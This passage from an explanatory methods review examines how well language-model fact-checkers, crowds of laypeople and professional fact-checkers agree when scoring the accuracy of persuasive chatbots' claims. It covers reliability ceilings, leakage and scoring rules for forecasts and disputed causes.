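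| Fact-checkers in the average | All articles (*r* = 0.62) | Political (*r* = 0.56) | Non-political (*r* = 0.69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

A checker that makes no errors could therefore have a correlation of only 0.75 with a single professional's ratings of political articles, but a correlation of 0.75 with the average of ten professionals would show that the checker makes errors of its own. Dividing an observed correlation by its ceiling, the highest correlation an error-free checker could reach, gives a rough estimate of how well the checker tracks what the professionals' ratings have in common. For example, an observed correlation of 0.80 with a ceiling of 0.91 gives 0.88.

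These estimates assume that the fact-checkers' errors are independent. If all three read the same mistaken newspaper report, they will make the same mistake, and the formula will count their shared error as agreement on the truth, making the reliability estimate too high. A perfect checker would lose marks for disagreeing with them on that article, while a model checker that relied on the same report would gain marks. With enough shared mistakes, the model could even exceed the supposed ceiling.

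Allen and colleagues' data give some reason for caution. The correlations between pairs of fact-checkers ranged from 0.53 to 0.81. With three pairs and an average of 0.62, the remaining correlation must also have been about 0.53. So two of the fact-checkers agreed closely with each other, and the third agreed only moderately with either. The correlations alone don't show why. If the two who agreed closely were simply better at the job, the ceiling for the average of all three is about 0.92. If all three were equally good and the close pair shared sources or habits, the ceiling is about 0.84.

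A second panel of four experienced journalists rated the same articles, with an average correlation of 0.67 between them. If all the errors were independent, the two panels' average ratings should have had a correlation of about 0.86, but the actual correlation was 0.81. Chance could explain part of this small gap, but it is also what one would expect if the members of each panel had picked up some of the same habits. The three freelancers on the first panel had discussed their first 20 articles together, and the four journalists had recently completed the same fellowship.

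The 0.62 correlation is also specific to those 207 articles. Facebook's software had picked out many doubtful ones, so they probably varied more in accuracy than a chatbot's claims do. The same fact-checkers would show a lower correlation on claims that varied less. Researchers who test a model checker therefore need to measure agreement between their own fact-checkers on their own claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues could do with the two professionals they hired. The conspiracy study used only one professional, so it could not measure agreement or estimate the ceiling.

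## Can groups of ordinary people stand in for fact-checkers?

A panel of ten professional fact-checkers would give a much more reliable reference verdict than one or two, but few research teams can afford ten. Ordinary people cost less and are easier to find. Each is usually a worse judge than a professional, but the average of many ratings can be much better than a typical single rating. How much better depends on the kind of mistakes people make.

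### What averaging can and can't fix

In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton described a contest at a country fair to guess the weight of an ox. Nobody guessed correctly, but the average guess was only one pound off, according to Tech Policy Press. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so most of the errors cancelled out.

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, give a simple model of when this works. They treat each rating as the sum of three parts:

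rating = truth + group offset + rater noise

Truth is the score the item deserves. Rater noise is one person's error, for example because they were tired or distracted. The group offset is the error a whole pool of raters shares on that item, perhaps because they lack the necessary expertise or mostly have the same politics.

As with the fact-checkers' scores in the previous section, averaging *n* ratings reduces only the independent errors. Noise with a standard deviation (roughly, a typical size) of σ shrinks to σ/√*n*, but the group offset *b* stays the same. The typical error of the average is therefore

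√(*b*² + σ²/*n*)

Suppose the claim in the invented bus message that ridership rose 30% deserves an accuracy score of 40 out of 100. Raters score it 20 points too high on average because many of them remember a headline that repeated the wrong figure, and their individual scores vary around that average with a standard deviation of 25 points. One rater will typically be off by 32 points, and the average of 25 raters by 21. The average of 1,000 raters will still be off by 20, because averaging reduces the individual noise but not the error that raters share.

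Averaging may also help other crowds less than it helped Galton's. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a paper on combining language models' forecasts, cites large analyses of professional forecasters in which the crowd's average was often only modestly better than a randomly chosen member. Averaging helps more when the members' errors are less correlated.

As with professionals, laypeople can agree closely and still share an error. In Resnick and colleagues' data, the ratings of two laypeople who had searched for evidence correlated at 0.47, and the average ratings of two random groups of 18 correlated at 0.94. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts almost exactly that increase, whether or not the raters share an error. When one group was liberal and the other conservative, the correlation was 0.88, so the members of at least one group shared errors that averaging didn't remove.

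### Half a minute per headline

Allen and colleagues had three professionals research 207 news articles, and had 1,128 Americans rate the same articles on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person rated 20 articles on the same seven scales as the professionals, but saw only the headline and opening sentence and did no research. Half of the participants also saw which website had published the article. On average, participants spent 36 seconds on each article.

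About 100 people rated each article. The researchers drew random crowds of different sizes from these raters, always half Democrats and half Republicans, and compared each crowd's average rating with the average of the three fact-checkers. When raters could see the publisher, a crowd of 8 reached a correlation of 0.58, not significantly below the 0.62 between pairs of fact-checkers. A crowd of 22 reached 0.66, significantly above the fact-checkers' 0.62. When raters couldn't see the publisher, it took a crowd of 12 to reach 0.57.

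Allen and colleagues conclude that a small, balanced crowd can match professionals who research the full article, but the main comparison slightly favours the crowd. The 0.62 is a correlation between individual fact-checkers, while the crowd's 0.66 is a correlation with the average of three, which is more reliable. Under the assumptions used for the ceilings in the previous section, a fourth equally good fact-checker would correlate at about 0.79 × 0.91 = 0.72 with that average. The equivalent figures are 0.67 for the political articles and 0.77 for the others. The crowd agreed with the professionals about equally well on both kinds, so it roughly matched one professional on politics but probably not on other topics.

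The crowd was also less accurate on articles that divided the fact-checkers, where a researcher would most want help. Allen and colleagues tested how often a crowd of 26 gave a higher rating to an article that most fact-checkers called "true" than to one that they did not. The crowd got the order right 90–92% of the time for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed, and 74–78% of the time for the rest. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since the fact-checkers' own verdict on those articles is uncertain.

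### Fresh stories from unreliable sites

In *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) review research on crowd ratings and judge the ratings favourably. Three of the four researchers also wrote the 2021 study, so tests by other teams are especially useful.

The study least favourable to crowds is *Moderating with the Mob*, by Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021). They picked popular stories from low-quality news sites every day for 39 days, 135 in all, and collected every rating within 72 hours of publication. About 90 American adults and several professional fact-checkers evaluated each story. The researchers measured how often a verdict matched the professionals' most common verdict.

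A single professional matched the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Crowds that simply voted stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. Machine-learning models that used the crowd's answers as input did better. The best reached 68%, compared with a professional benchmark of 69.4% on the same articles.

Zeve Sanderson and Joshua Tucker, two members of Godel's team, compare the two studies in a Tech Policy Press article. Godel and colleagues' stories all came from sites known to publish false news, whereas Allen and colleagues also used articles from mainstream outlets, whose accuracy laypeople seem to judge better. Many of Allen and colleagues' articles were months or years old, so the facts were well established by the time the crowd rated them. Godel and colleagues' raters also received the whole article, while Allen and colleagues' raters read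 less. Any of these differences could explain the gap.

As with the fresh stories, nobody has fact-checked the exact wording of a chatbot's claim before. But many of the claims chatbots repeat are old, and evidence on those may be easy to find.

### Letting the crowd look things up

Resnick and colleagues tested whether research helps laypeople judge articles, using 368 articles from both of those studies. One group only opened each article and rated how misleading it was. A second group first searched for evidence and submitted the best link they found. A third group reviewed up to four of the second group's links. In each condition, 54 people rated each article, split equally among liberals, moderates and conservatives.

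The researchers then used the same test for panels of laypeople and panels of journalists, measuring how well each panel's average rating predicted the rating of one journalist who was not on it.

| | Opened the article | Searched for evidence | Reviewed others' links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Laypeople needed to match one journalist | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
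| Laypeople needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7 | 14 |
| Laypeople needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15 | more than 54 |

About eight laypeople who did no research did as well as one journalist, which broadly supports Allen and colleagues. But even 54 laypeople did not do as well as two journalists, presumably because averaging had already removed most of the random error and left a bias the group shared.

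People who reviewed links agreed with each other more than people who searched for themselves, but large panels of them predicted the journalists' judgments less well. Resnick and colleagues suggest that looking at the same links may have led them to make similar errors. The searchers' individual judgments were noisier, but more of their errors cancelled out when combined.

There are two reasons to be careful with the result for searchers. Only 28% of the people assigned to that condition passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only opened the article, so the searchers may have been more diligent to begin with. Searching may also have led laypeople to the same published fact-checks that the journalists found, which would raise their agreement with the journalists whether or not those fact-checks were right. On the stories from Godel and colleagues' collection, research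 hardly changed the agreement between liberals and conservatives (0.83 without it, 0.83 and 0.85 with it), perhaps because there was less to find about those stories.

Cost is another obstacle. Resnick and colleagues paid $1 per rating for research, so four searchers cost $4 per article. At that price, using four searchers per claim to match the standard of a single journalist would cost about $1.9 million for the 466,769 claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' study. A crowd is more practical for testing an AI fact-checker on a small sample.

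### The 80 statements

Lin and colleagues used a crowd to test whether political bias in their model checker explained why it had rated the pro-Trump AI as less accurate than the pro-Harris AI. The checker was a web-searching model from Perplexity. The researchers recruited 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans to rate a representative set of 80 AI statements from the American experiment. Each person rated about two statements, so each statement received about 20 ratings.

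The participants saw each statement together with Perplexity's evaluation of it and rated, on a 6-point scale, how much they agreed with the evaluation, not how accurate the statement was. The average rating was 4.37. Averages for individual statements ranged from 3.63 to 5.46, so all 80 were above the midpoint of 3.5.

This is decent evidence against blatant bias. If the checker had given very low scores to one candidate's side, a balanced crowd would probably have rejected at least a few. It is much weaker evidence that the scores are correct, because participants had already seen the verdict they were supposed to test.

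People who don't know whether a statement about a candidate's healthcare plan is true will probably find a confident explanation convincing. The 6-point scale has no neutral option, so they have to lean one way, and agreeing is easier. The explanation is also a short argument written by a language model, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that such messages can change opinions. The crowd's agreement may therefore partly measure how persuasive the checker's explanations were.

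It is also unclear whether participants who agreed with the checker were agreeing with its score or its explanation. In one published example, the checker gave 0 out of 100 to a passage praising Kamala Harris's transparency, with the explanation that the passage was subjective and biased, "making it difficult to assess its factual accuracy". A reader could accept that explanation and still think 0 was the wrong score for a passage that is difficult to assess.

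The average hides some disagreement too. An overall 4.37 could mean that both parties agreed mildly, or that Democrats averaged 5.0 and Republicans 3.7. And with 20 raters per statement, the lowest averages are imprecise. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 1.3, a plausible figure for a 6-point scale, each average would have a standard error of about 0.3, so 3.63 would be indistinguishable from the midpoint.

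Lin and colleagues support the test with earlier findings that averaged lay ratings come close to professionals' ratings. But the laypeople in Allen and colleagues' study rated the articles without seeing anyone else's verdict, so their errors were made separately and could cancel out. Twenty people who have all read the same explanation share a source of error, like Resnick and colleagues' participants who reviewed the same links.

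The researchers could have run a stronger test without collecting more ratings. They could have asked twenty people per statement to search for evidence and score the statement themselves, then compared those scores with Perplexity's. Twenty is more than the 15 who matched three journalists in Resnick and colleagues' study. Even in the original design, the researchers could have shown some participants an altered score, such as 85 instead of 45. If people agreed with the altered scores about as often as with the real ones, the 4.37 would mean very little.

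### Which claims suit a crowd

Crowds should do best on claims that most people already know something about or can settle with a quick search. For example, local news reports would confirm that the city halved its bus fares in 2022, and an occasional careless rater would hardly affect the average. However, Hackenburg and colleagues told their extractor to skip very obvious claims, so the list would leave out the ones that are easiest for a crowd to check.

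Precise statistics are harder for ordinary people to judge. Allen and colleagues note that almost anyone can tell that "the earth is round" is true and "the earth is a cube" is false, but few people know whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep at its deepest point. In the bus message, rises of 18% and 30% both sound reasonable. A claim that road deaths fell 12% after adjusting for traffic would be even harder to check, because a rater would have to find the right data and understand the adjustment. Many would probably accept the figure or copy the first search result, and either habit leads raters to make the same error.

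*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) compares crowd ratings with verdicts from PolitiFact and RMIT ABC Fact Check, an Australian service. Crowd scores rose from false to true statements, as expected, and the rise was clearer after neighbouring labels were merged. This suggests that crowds separate broad categories better than fine degrees of accuracy. They may therefore struggle with exaggerated figures, which often differ from the truth only by degree.

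Crowds can also use the work of professional fact-checkers. In Community Notes, a system on the social network X, volunteers write and rate corrective notes under posts. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Community Notes*, confirm that people consider notes more helpful when they cite professional fact-checkers, although few notes do. When a chatbot has just made up a figure, there is no fact-check of it for a crowd to cite.

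Sanderson and Tucker point out that people who write false news design it to look credible, whereas an ox does not hide its weight. A model tuned to persuade may likewise favour claims that ordinary people find plausible. Crowd raters are much like the people the model is meant to convince, so a false claim that convinces the participants will often convince the raters too. The raters' group offset would then be largest for the most persuasive models, and the crowd would overrate the accuracy of those models.

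## How does a language model check claims, and how well does it match people?

A language model checked every claim in Hackenburg and colleagues' study between 1 April and 18 May 2025, averaging almost 10,000 a day. How much to trust the results depends on how a checker scores claims and how closely its scores match those of professionals.

### One claim from start to finish

In Hackenburg and colleagues' pipeline, a program inserted each extracted claim into a fixed prompt and sent it to gpt-4o-search-preview, a version of GPT-4o that can search the web. For example, the claim might be "Bus ridership rose 30% in the year after the 2022 fare cut", taken from the invented bus message with the city's name filled in. In the prompt, the model is instructed to act as an expert fact-checker and rate the claim's "overall veracity" from 0 to 100, using its own knowledge and trustworthy sources it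 finds online. The search tool adds extracts from the pages it finds to the model's input. One extract might come from the bus operator's annual report, which puts the rise at 18%. The model then returns a score, perhaps 35, with a brief explanation and links to its sources.

The prompt defines only the two ends of the scale. It doesn't explain what a 35 means or how much credit to give an exaggerated figure, so scores in between depend on the model's own tendencies. Those tendencies affect the results because Hackenburg and colleagues counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

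The prompt also asks for the score before the explanation. Because a language model writes its answer from beginning to end, the search results can influence the score but the written explanation can't. A reader who finds the explanation sensible therefore learns little about why the model chose 35 and not 55.

Giving the checker so little information has an advantage. The prompt doesn't identify the AI that made the claim or include that AI's instructions, so the checker can't mark down Grok-3 because of its name. GPT-4o had also rewritten every claim during extraction, which must have removed most of the differences in tone between the persuading models.

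The checker isn't given the date of the conversation. The conversations ran from 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025, and the model checked the earliest ones about four months after they took place. If a chatbot correctly gave the latest inflation rate in December but the extracted claim didn't mention the month, the checker might compare the figure with the rate for April and mark it wrong.

Lin and colleagues' checker, Perplexity's Sonar Huge, scored whole messages from the American experiment on the same scale. The paper's supplement gives examples of content that the checker judged accurate or inaccurate. In one, a chatbot told a participant that Kamala Harris supported Medicare for All, a government health insurance plan. The checker gave the passage 25 and explained that, according to recent sources, her 2024 campaign no longer backed the policy. A model without web search could easily have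 missed the change.

### Two professionals and 198 messages

To test their checker, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers, through the KSJ fact-checking project and Upwork, to score the 198 messages in the validation sample. The researchers compared the average accuracy of each message, not the scores of single claims. Comparing single claims would have been difficult because the professionals drew up their own lists of claims, which may not have matched GPT-4o's. Errors on single claims partly cancel out within a message, so the checker probably agrees with people less well on single claims than on message averages.

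| Scores compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model and professional A | 0.69 |
| Model and professional B | 0.84 |
| Model and the average of A and B | 0.84 |
| Professional A and professional B | 0.67 |

The model agreed with each professional at least as closely as the professionals agreed with each other, which is good evidence that it judged these messages about as well as a person would.

The correlations can also give a rough idea of how good each judge was. Suppose each judge's scores consist of a part that all three have in common, ideally the message's true accuracy, and errors that are independent of the other judges' errors. The correlation between two judges is then the product of their separate correlations with the common part. Writing these as *a*, *b* and *m* for the two professionals and the model gives three equations:

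*ab* = 0.67, *am* = 0.69, *bm* = 0.84

The solution is *a* = 0.74, *b* = 0.90 and *m* = 0.93. On this reading, professional A was the weakest of the three and the model was about as good as professional B.

Alternatively, the two professionals may have been equally good, and the model may have agreed more closely with B because it and B made some of the same mistakes, for example by relying on the top search results. The model's figure would then fall to about 0.84, against 0.82 for each professional. The model would still appear no worse than a professional, unless it shared errors with both.

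However, the choice of messages raised all of these correlations. Hackenburg and colleagues picked the 198 so that the model's accuracy scores for them were spread evenly from 0 to 100, because a random sample would have contained few inaccurate messages and would hardly have tested whether the checker could spot one. But messages from the same version of GPT-4o had an average accuracy score of 81 in the first experiment, so its ordinary messages can't have been spread so evenly. Since correlations are higher when the scores vary more, the model's scores would correlate less closely with people's on a random sample.

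A standard formula shows by how much. Let *r* be the correlation in the sample and *s* the standard deviation of the model's scores among ordinary messages, divided by their standard deviation in the sample. If people's scores scatter about equally widely around every level of the model's scores, the correlation among ordinary messages is

*rs* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*s*²)

Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of about 29. The table starts with that value and shows how the 0.84 changes as the spread shrinks.

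| Standard deviation of the model's scores | Expected correlation with the professionals' average |
|---|---|
| 29 (the validation sample) | 0.84 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.73 |
| 15 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.47 |

The standard error that Hackenburg and colleagues report for this version of GPT-4o implies that its conversation averages had a standard deviation of at most about 24 points in the first experiment. Single messages vary somewhat more than whole conversations, so a standard deviation of 20 to 25 points seems reasonable for ordinary messages. That would put the correlation between about 0.73 and 0.80, making the scores less useful for telling typical messages apart than 0.84 suggests. This doesn't make the model worse than a person, because the two professionals would also agree less with each other on such messages.

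Even in the sample, the scores matched fairly loosely. If the professionals' scores were about as spread out as the model's, the professionals' average score typically differed by about 16 points from the value predicted from the model's score. Errors of that size matter little in an average over thousands of messages if they go in both directions and mostly cancel out, but a correlation can't show whether they do.

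The sample also came from a single persuading model, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was the most accurate of the four models in the third experiment, with 89% of its claims rated accurate. Much of the evidence for the persuasion–accuracy tradeoff comes from comparing this model with others such as GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which made many more claims and had a lower share rated accurate. The professionals rated no messages from those models, so the sample couldn't have shown whether the checker is, for instance, too harsh on dense, detailed writing.

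### The 207 news links

Lin and colleagues tested Sonar Pro, another Perplexity model, on 207 news articles that three professionals had already rated for Allen and colleagues. They had the model rate each article's link three times and averaged the results. This average had a correlation of 0.79 with the average of the professionals' scores. Lin and colleagues note that this is significantly higher than the average correlation between pairs of professionals, which was 0.62.

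That comparison unfairly favours the model, just as it favoured Allen and colleagues' crowds. The model's correlation with the professionals' average should be compared with the 0.72 expected of a fourth professional. Lin and colleagues also report that the model's correlation with each individual professional averages 0.69, which can fairly be compared with the 0.62 between professionals. The model is ahead by 0.07 on both fair comparisons, compared with 0.17 on the unfair one.

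The researchers also tested whether the model could separate true articles from the rest. They counted an article as true if "true" was the professionals' most common label, and grouped "misleading", "false" and undecided articles together. They then calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true article gets a higher score than a randomly chosen article from the other group. An AUC of 1 means every true article scores higher than every article in the other group, and guessing gives 0.5.

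Suppose a checker gives two true articles scores of 85 and 60, and three other articles scores of 70, 40 and 10. There are six ways to pair a true article with one of the others. The checker scores the true article higher in every pair except 60 and 70, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. AUC stands for "area under the curve". The curve plots the share of true articles above each possible cut-off against the share of other articles above it. The area under the curve equals the fraction of pairs the checker puts in the right order.

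The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the checker halved all five scores, the AUC would still be 0.83, but the number of articles scoring above 50 would drop from three to none. So a high AUC is no evidence that an accuracy share based on a cut-off of 50 is right.

| Articles | AUC of Sonar Pro | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 207 | 0.91 | 0.87–0.94 |
| 114 on which the professionals were unanimous | 0.97 | 0.94–0.99 |
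| 93 on which they were not | 0.79 | 0.69–0.89 |

By the same measure, Allen and colleagues' crowds of 26 people reached 0.90–0.92 for unanimous articles and 0.74–0.78 for the others. The groups aren't identical, because Allen and colleagues counted about 102 unanimous articles, not 114. The model was clearly better than a crowd on the unanimous articles and about as good on the others.

The larger problem is that the test had Sonar Pro rate news links, while Sonar Huge rated the messages from the American experiment. The two models probably work in similar ways, but Lin and colleagues don't report how well Sonar Huge rates the links.

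A news link also normally shows which website published the article, so a model that simply favored established newspapers over obscure sites would have got many of the 207 right. A chatbot's paragraph about a candidate's tax plan has no publisher, and it often mixes facts with praise.

Hackenburg and colleagues' validation is more relevant because their professionals rated the kind of text that the checker was meant to judge. Lin and colleagues' test has a better reference verdict because it uses three professionals instead of two. However, Lin and colleagues tested the checker on their own AI messages only with a crowd of Democrats and Republicans, who saw its verdicts before agreeing with them.

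### Getting the same answer twice

A language model can give different answers to the same question, and its search results can change from day to day. Sonar Pro rated every link three times, so Lin and colleagues could measure how much its scores varied. They report an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.98. An ICC compares the differences between items with the differences between repeated ratings of the same item, and it approaches 1 when the repeated ratings are nearly identical.

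The version they used describes the average of the three ratings. For a single rating, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.94, which is still very high. Random variation is therefore a minor problem for this checker, and rating each item once would be nearly as reliable as rating it three times.

Ratings can be consistent and still wrong. If the first search result misreported the rise in bus ridership as 30%, a checker that relied on it might score the chatbot's claim 95 every time, and averaging more runs would not correct the error. The professionals in Allen and colleagues' study agreed with each other far less than repeated runs of Sonar Pro did, but their separate judgements were a much more useful check on one another.

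An ICC from ratings made close together can't show whether a checking procedure stays stable over months either, and Hackenburg and colleagues' figures give some reason to doubt that it does. Their second and third experiments both used GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with the same 697 political issues. The share of claims rated accurate rose from about 80% in the second experiment to 89% in the third for GPT-4o, and from 70% to 81% for GPT-4.5. A change in how often the models were told to argue with facts doesn't explain the rise, because GPT-4.5's share also rose from 56% to 72% under that instruction alone.

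Those gaps are much too large to be due to chance, and they are about as large as some of the differences between models that the study is known for. OpenAI may have changed the models between experiments without renaming them, participants may have steered the conversations differently, or the extractor or checker may have behaved differently on the two batches. We can't tell which from the published figures. Comparisons within one experiment avoid most of these problems, so they are more reliable than comparisons of accuracy figures from different experiments.

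### A harder test with PolitiFact's labels

Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports much less favourable results from a preprint led by Matthew DeVerna, a researcher at the university. DeVerna and colleagues gave 15 language models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had checked over 18 years, and asked each model to predict which of PolitiFact's six labels each claim had received.

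They measured success with a statistic called macro F1. For each label, precision is the share of the model's uses of that label that match PolitiFact's, and recall is the share of PolitiFact's uses that the model matched. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. It runs from 0 to 1. If all six labels were equally common, random guessing would give about 0.17.

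Models that relied on what they had learned in training scored between roughly 0.1 and 0.3, little better than guessing. Models with built-in reasoning, which work through a problem before they answer, gained only 0.06 on average. Web search helped more, but the gain varied by company. OpenAI's search models improved moderately, while Google's had trouble finding useful information and rarely cited relevant sources.

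Models of the same general kind agree closely with professionals in one study and do little better than chance in another. Much of the difference comes from how the studies count errors. For example, a checker might rate claims one step too leniently, calling "pants on fire" claims "false", "false" claims "mostly false", and so on, and get only the "true" claims right. If the six labels are equally common, its macro F1 is only 0.11, but its correlation with PolitiFact is 0.98 when the labels are turned into numbers from 0 to 5.

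Correlation gives almost full credit for ratings that are close but wrong, while macro F1 gives none. Matching PolitiFact's labels is also a strict standard, because even the *Washington Post*'s fact-checkers often rated the same statement differently.

The benchmark is thus some evidence that models struggle with fine distinctions, such as whether a claim is half true or mostly false, but poor evidence that a model checker can't rank claims from worse to better. Trouble with these distinctions is a problem for accuracy shares, because a cut-off of 50 falls in that part of the scale.

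The test results are also only a rough guide to how well the two studies' checkers perform. Perplexity's models were not among the 15, and Stanford notes that results may change as companies update their products.

### When the answer is already online

DeVerna and colleagues also tried giving the models better evidence. They built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checking articles and supplied the most relevant ones with each claim. This more than tripled macro F1 on average, and the best combination rose from 0.27 without the summaries to 0.90 with them.

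The researchers conclude that models mainly lack access to the right information, not the ability to reason about it. The result shows that a model can read a fact-check and apply it to the right claim. But a summary of PolitiFact's article usually reveals PolitiFact's conclusion, so the models no longer had to judge the claim themselves. The 0.90 therefore reflects how well models find and read fact-checks more than how well they check claims.

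Ordinary web search can have the same effect on a smaller scale. Stanford reports that the search models cited PolitiFact more than any other source, although their task was to predict PolitiFact's verdict. This is a form of leakage, in which the model being tested has access to the answers, so it scores higher than it would on new questions.

The 207 news links may have the same problem. Many were doubtful stories that had been online for years when Sonar Pro rated them, so fact-checkers had probably written about some of them by then. The model may have found those articles, in which case its agreement with the three professionals partly reflects other fact-checkers' work.

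In everyday use, if a chatbot repeats a rumour that PolitiFact has already examined, a checker should find the article and use it. But test results on such claims may not carry over to claims that nobody has checked, such as a statistic that a chatbot has just made up. Hackenburg and colleagues' validation is much less exposed to leakage, because a chatbot wrote the 198 messages for the experiment. Some of the claims in them must have been familiar, but nobody had published a verdict on those exact messages.

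Researchers could measure leakage fairly easily by repeating a validation with fact-checking websites removed from the search results and seeing how far agreement falls. Where a search tool doesn't allow this, they could compare agreement on claims for which the checker cited a fact-checking site with agreement on the rest.

### A model that checks its relatives

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o to check claims that often came from other versions of GPT-4o. Models trained on similar text may share the same errors, so the checking model may accept a false claim made by the persuading model. This would make the persuading model seem more accurate than it is, and would favour OpenAI's models over those from other companies.

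The prompt reduces this risk by instructing the checker to look for sources, but it also allows the checker to use its own knowledge. Searching won't help much either if a false figure is common online, since the search may return the same kind of page that led to the persuading model's error.

The results don't seem to reflect a simple bias towards OpenAI's models. In the second experiment, the checker rated about 70% of GPT-4.5's claims accurate, compared with 71% for Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model from Meta, and 83% for GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. In the third experiment, the two versions of GPT-4o were 12.5 percentage points apart. A general bias towards OpenAI's models can't explain such large differences among them, but it could still distort the comparison with Grok-3, which had the lowest share in the third experiment at 69%.

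Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o grade how well the persuading models had followed their instructions, and they warn that using one AI to evaluate another without human ratings "risks potentially introducing a degree of circularity". This concern applies less to the accuracy scores, because two professionals rated a sample. Versions of GPT-4o both wrote and judged those messages, so errors that the two versions shared should have shown up as disagreements with the professionals. There is no similar sample from another model family, which would show whether the checker treats the two families alike.

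In Lin and colleagues' American experiment, the persuading AI and the AI that checked its messages may have shared sources as well as training. The persuader combined GPT-4o with a Perplexity model, and the checker was another Perplexity model. If Perplexity's search led the persuader to an unreliable page, it may have led the checker to the same page, which would seem to confirm the claim.

In one comparison, the researchers took the opening exchanges of 400 participants, had 12 other language models write the AI's first reply, and scored these replies for accuracy with Sonar Huge. First replies from the system used in the experiment, GPT-4o with Perplexity, had an average accuracy of 66. GPT-4o on its own averaged 54, and the best of the 12 other models averaged 62.

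Up-to-date information probably made the replies more accurate, which would explain at least part of the gap. But the same gap could arise if the checker was more likely to approve material from its own search engine. Scoring both sets of replies with a checker that uses a different search engine would separate the two explanations. If GPT-4o with Perplexity kept about the same lead, shared sources could be ruled out as the main cause.

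### What a new validation would need

Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.84 describes one checker's agreement with two professionals about one persuading model in the spring of 2025. A later study can reuse the prompt, but it can't assume the same agreement if the company has replaced the search model or the persuading models are new. A better checker would probably raise the agreement, but better persuading models could lower it, since they may make fewer crude mistakes and more subtle ones.

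Researchers who compare persuading models most need to know whether the checker is equally strict with each of them. A constant error, such as scoring every model 10 points too high, doesn't change the difference between two models' average scores, but an error that affects one model more than another does. Researchers can't detect that second kind of error by correlating the checker's scores with people's scores on a single model's messages.

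Testing for this needn't be expensive. Two hundred messages could be enough, which is almost exactly the number that Hackenburg and colleagues paid two professionals to rate. In the validation sample, the professionals' average typically differed from the model-based prediction by about 16 points, so with 100 messages from each of two persuading models, a researcher could estimate the difference in the checker's strictness to within about 4 or 5 points either way. That is precise enough to be useful, because the two versions of GPT-4o were about 10 points apart on the 0–100 scale in the third experiment, and Grok-3 was 16 points behind the better of the two.

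## How are contested, unverifiable and misleading claims scored?

A checker can agree well with professionals overall and still score some kinds of claim almost arbitrarily. Political arguments contain many claims that no search can settle, such as promises about what a policy will do, and many true statements that leave a false impression. The prompt for Hackenburg and colleagues' checker has no rule for either kind, so the checker scores a forecast from 0 to 100, just as it scores a population figure.

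A researcher can drop such a claim, give it a middling score, mark it false or label it "can't tell". If nobody chooses a rule, the claim counts as accurate by default because the checker found nothing wrong with it. The table applies each rule to the invented bus message, whose explanation for the fall in deaths and forecast for other cities are unsettled. Of its other three claims, only the 30% rise in ridership is false.

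| Rule for the two unsettled claims | Result for the bus message |
|---|---|
| Drop them | 2 of 3 accurate (67%) |
| Label them "can't tell" | 2 accurate, 1 inaccurate, 2 undecided |
| Give them 50 | 2 of 5 accurate (40%) |
| Mark them false | 2 of 5 accurate (40%) |
| Accept them unless evidence refutes them | 4 of 5 accurate (80%) |

Scoring unverifiable claims at 50 produces the same share of accurate claims as marking them false, because only scores above 50 count as accurate. The average score would differ, however. A score of 50 also wouldn't distinguish unverifiable claims from half-right ones.

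### Forecasts and disputed causes

The bus message includes a forecast that any city that copies the fare cut "will see the same". If researchers drop forecasts, an AI could make one correct statement and ten wild promises and still have an accuracy share of 100%. If they mark forecasts false, they penalise the AI for arguing about policy at all, because the case for a policy usually depends on its future effects. Hackenburg and colleagues told the AI in their storytelling prompt to end with "future-focused storytelling about positive change", so marking forecasts false would lower its score for following instructions. A "can't tell" label avoids both problems, but it gives a sensible forecast and an absurd one the same verdict.

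Asking whether existing evidence supports the forecast is more informative. If five other cities had halved their fares and ridership had risen in four, "any city will see the same" would be overconfident, but "most cities will gain passengers" would be reasonable.

Lin and colleagues' checker seems to have judged one message this way. The AI had argued that Trump's emphasis on economic growth "could translate into" policies that help businesses develop cleaner technologies. The checker gave it 20 out of 100 because his administration had rolled back over 100 environmental regulations. That score is sensible as a judgement of how likely the forecast is, but the message only said that this could happen, which is hard to prove wrong. An accuracy score of 20 suggests the AI got its facts wrong.

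The bus message's explanation for the fall in deaths is hard to score for a different reason. Researchers agree that road deaths fell and that fewer people drove, but dispute whether the drop in driving caused the drop in deaths. Marking the claim false could be a mistake, since the researchers who believe it may be right. Marking it true would treat an open question as settled, and leaving it unscored would ignore what may be the most persuasive part of the message.

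The AI clearly expressed too much certainty. "Road deaths fell, perhaps because fewer people drove" would have been accurate. A checker could reasonably deduct points for the overstatement, as long as the researchers decide in advance how many.

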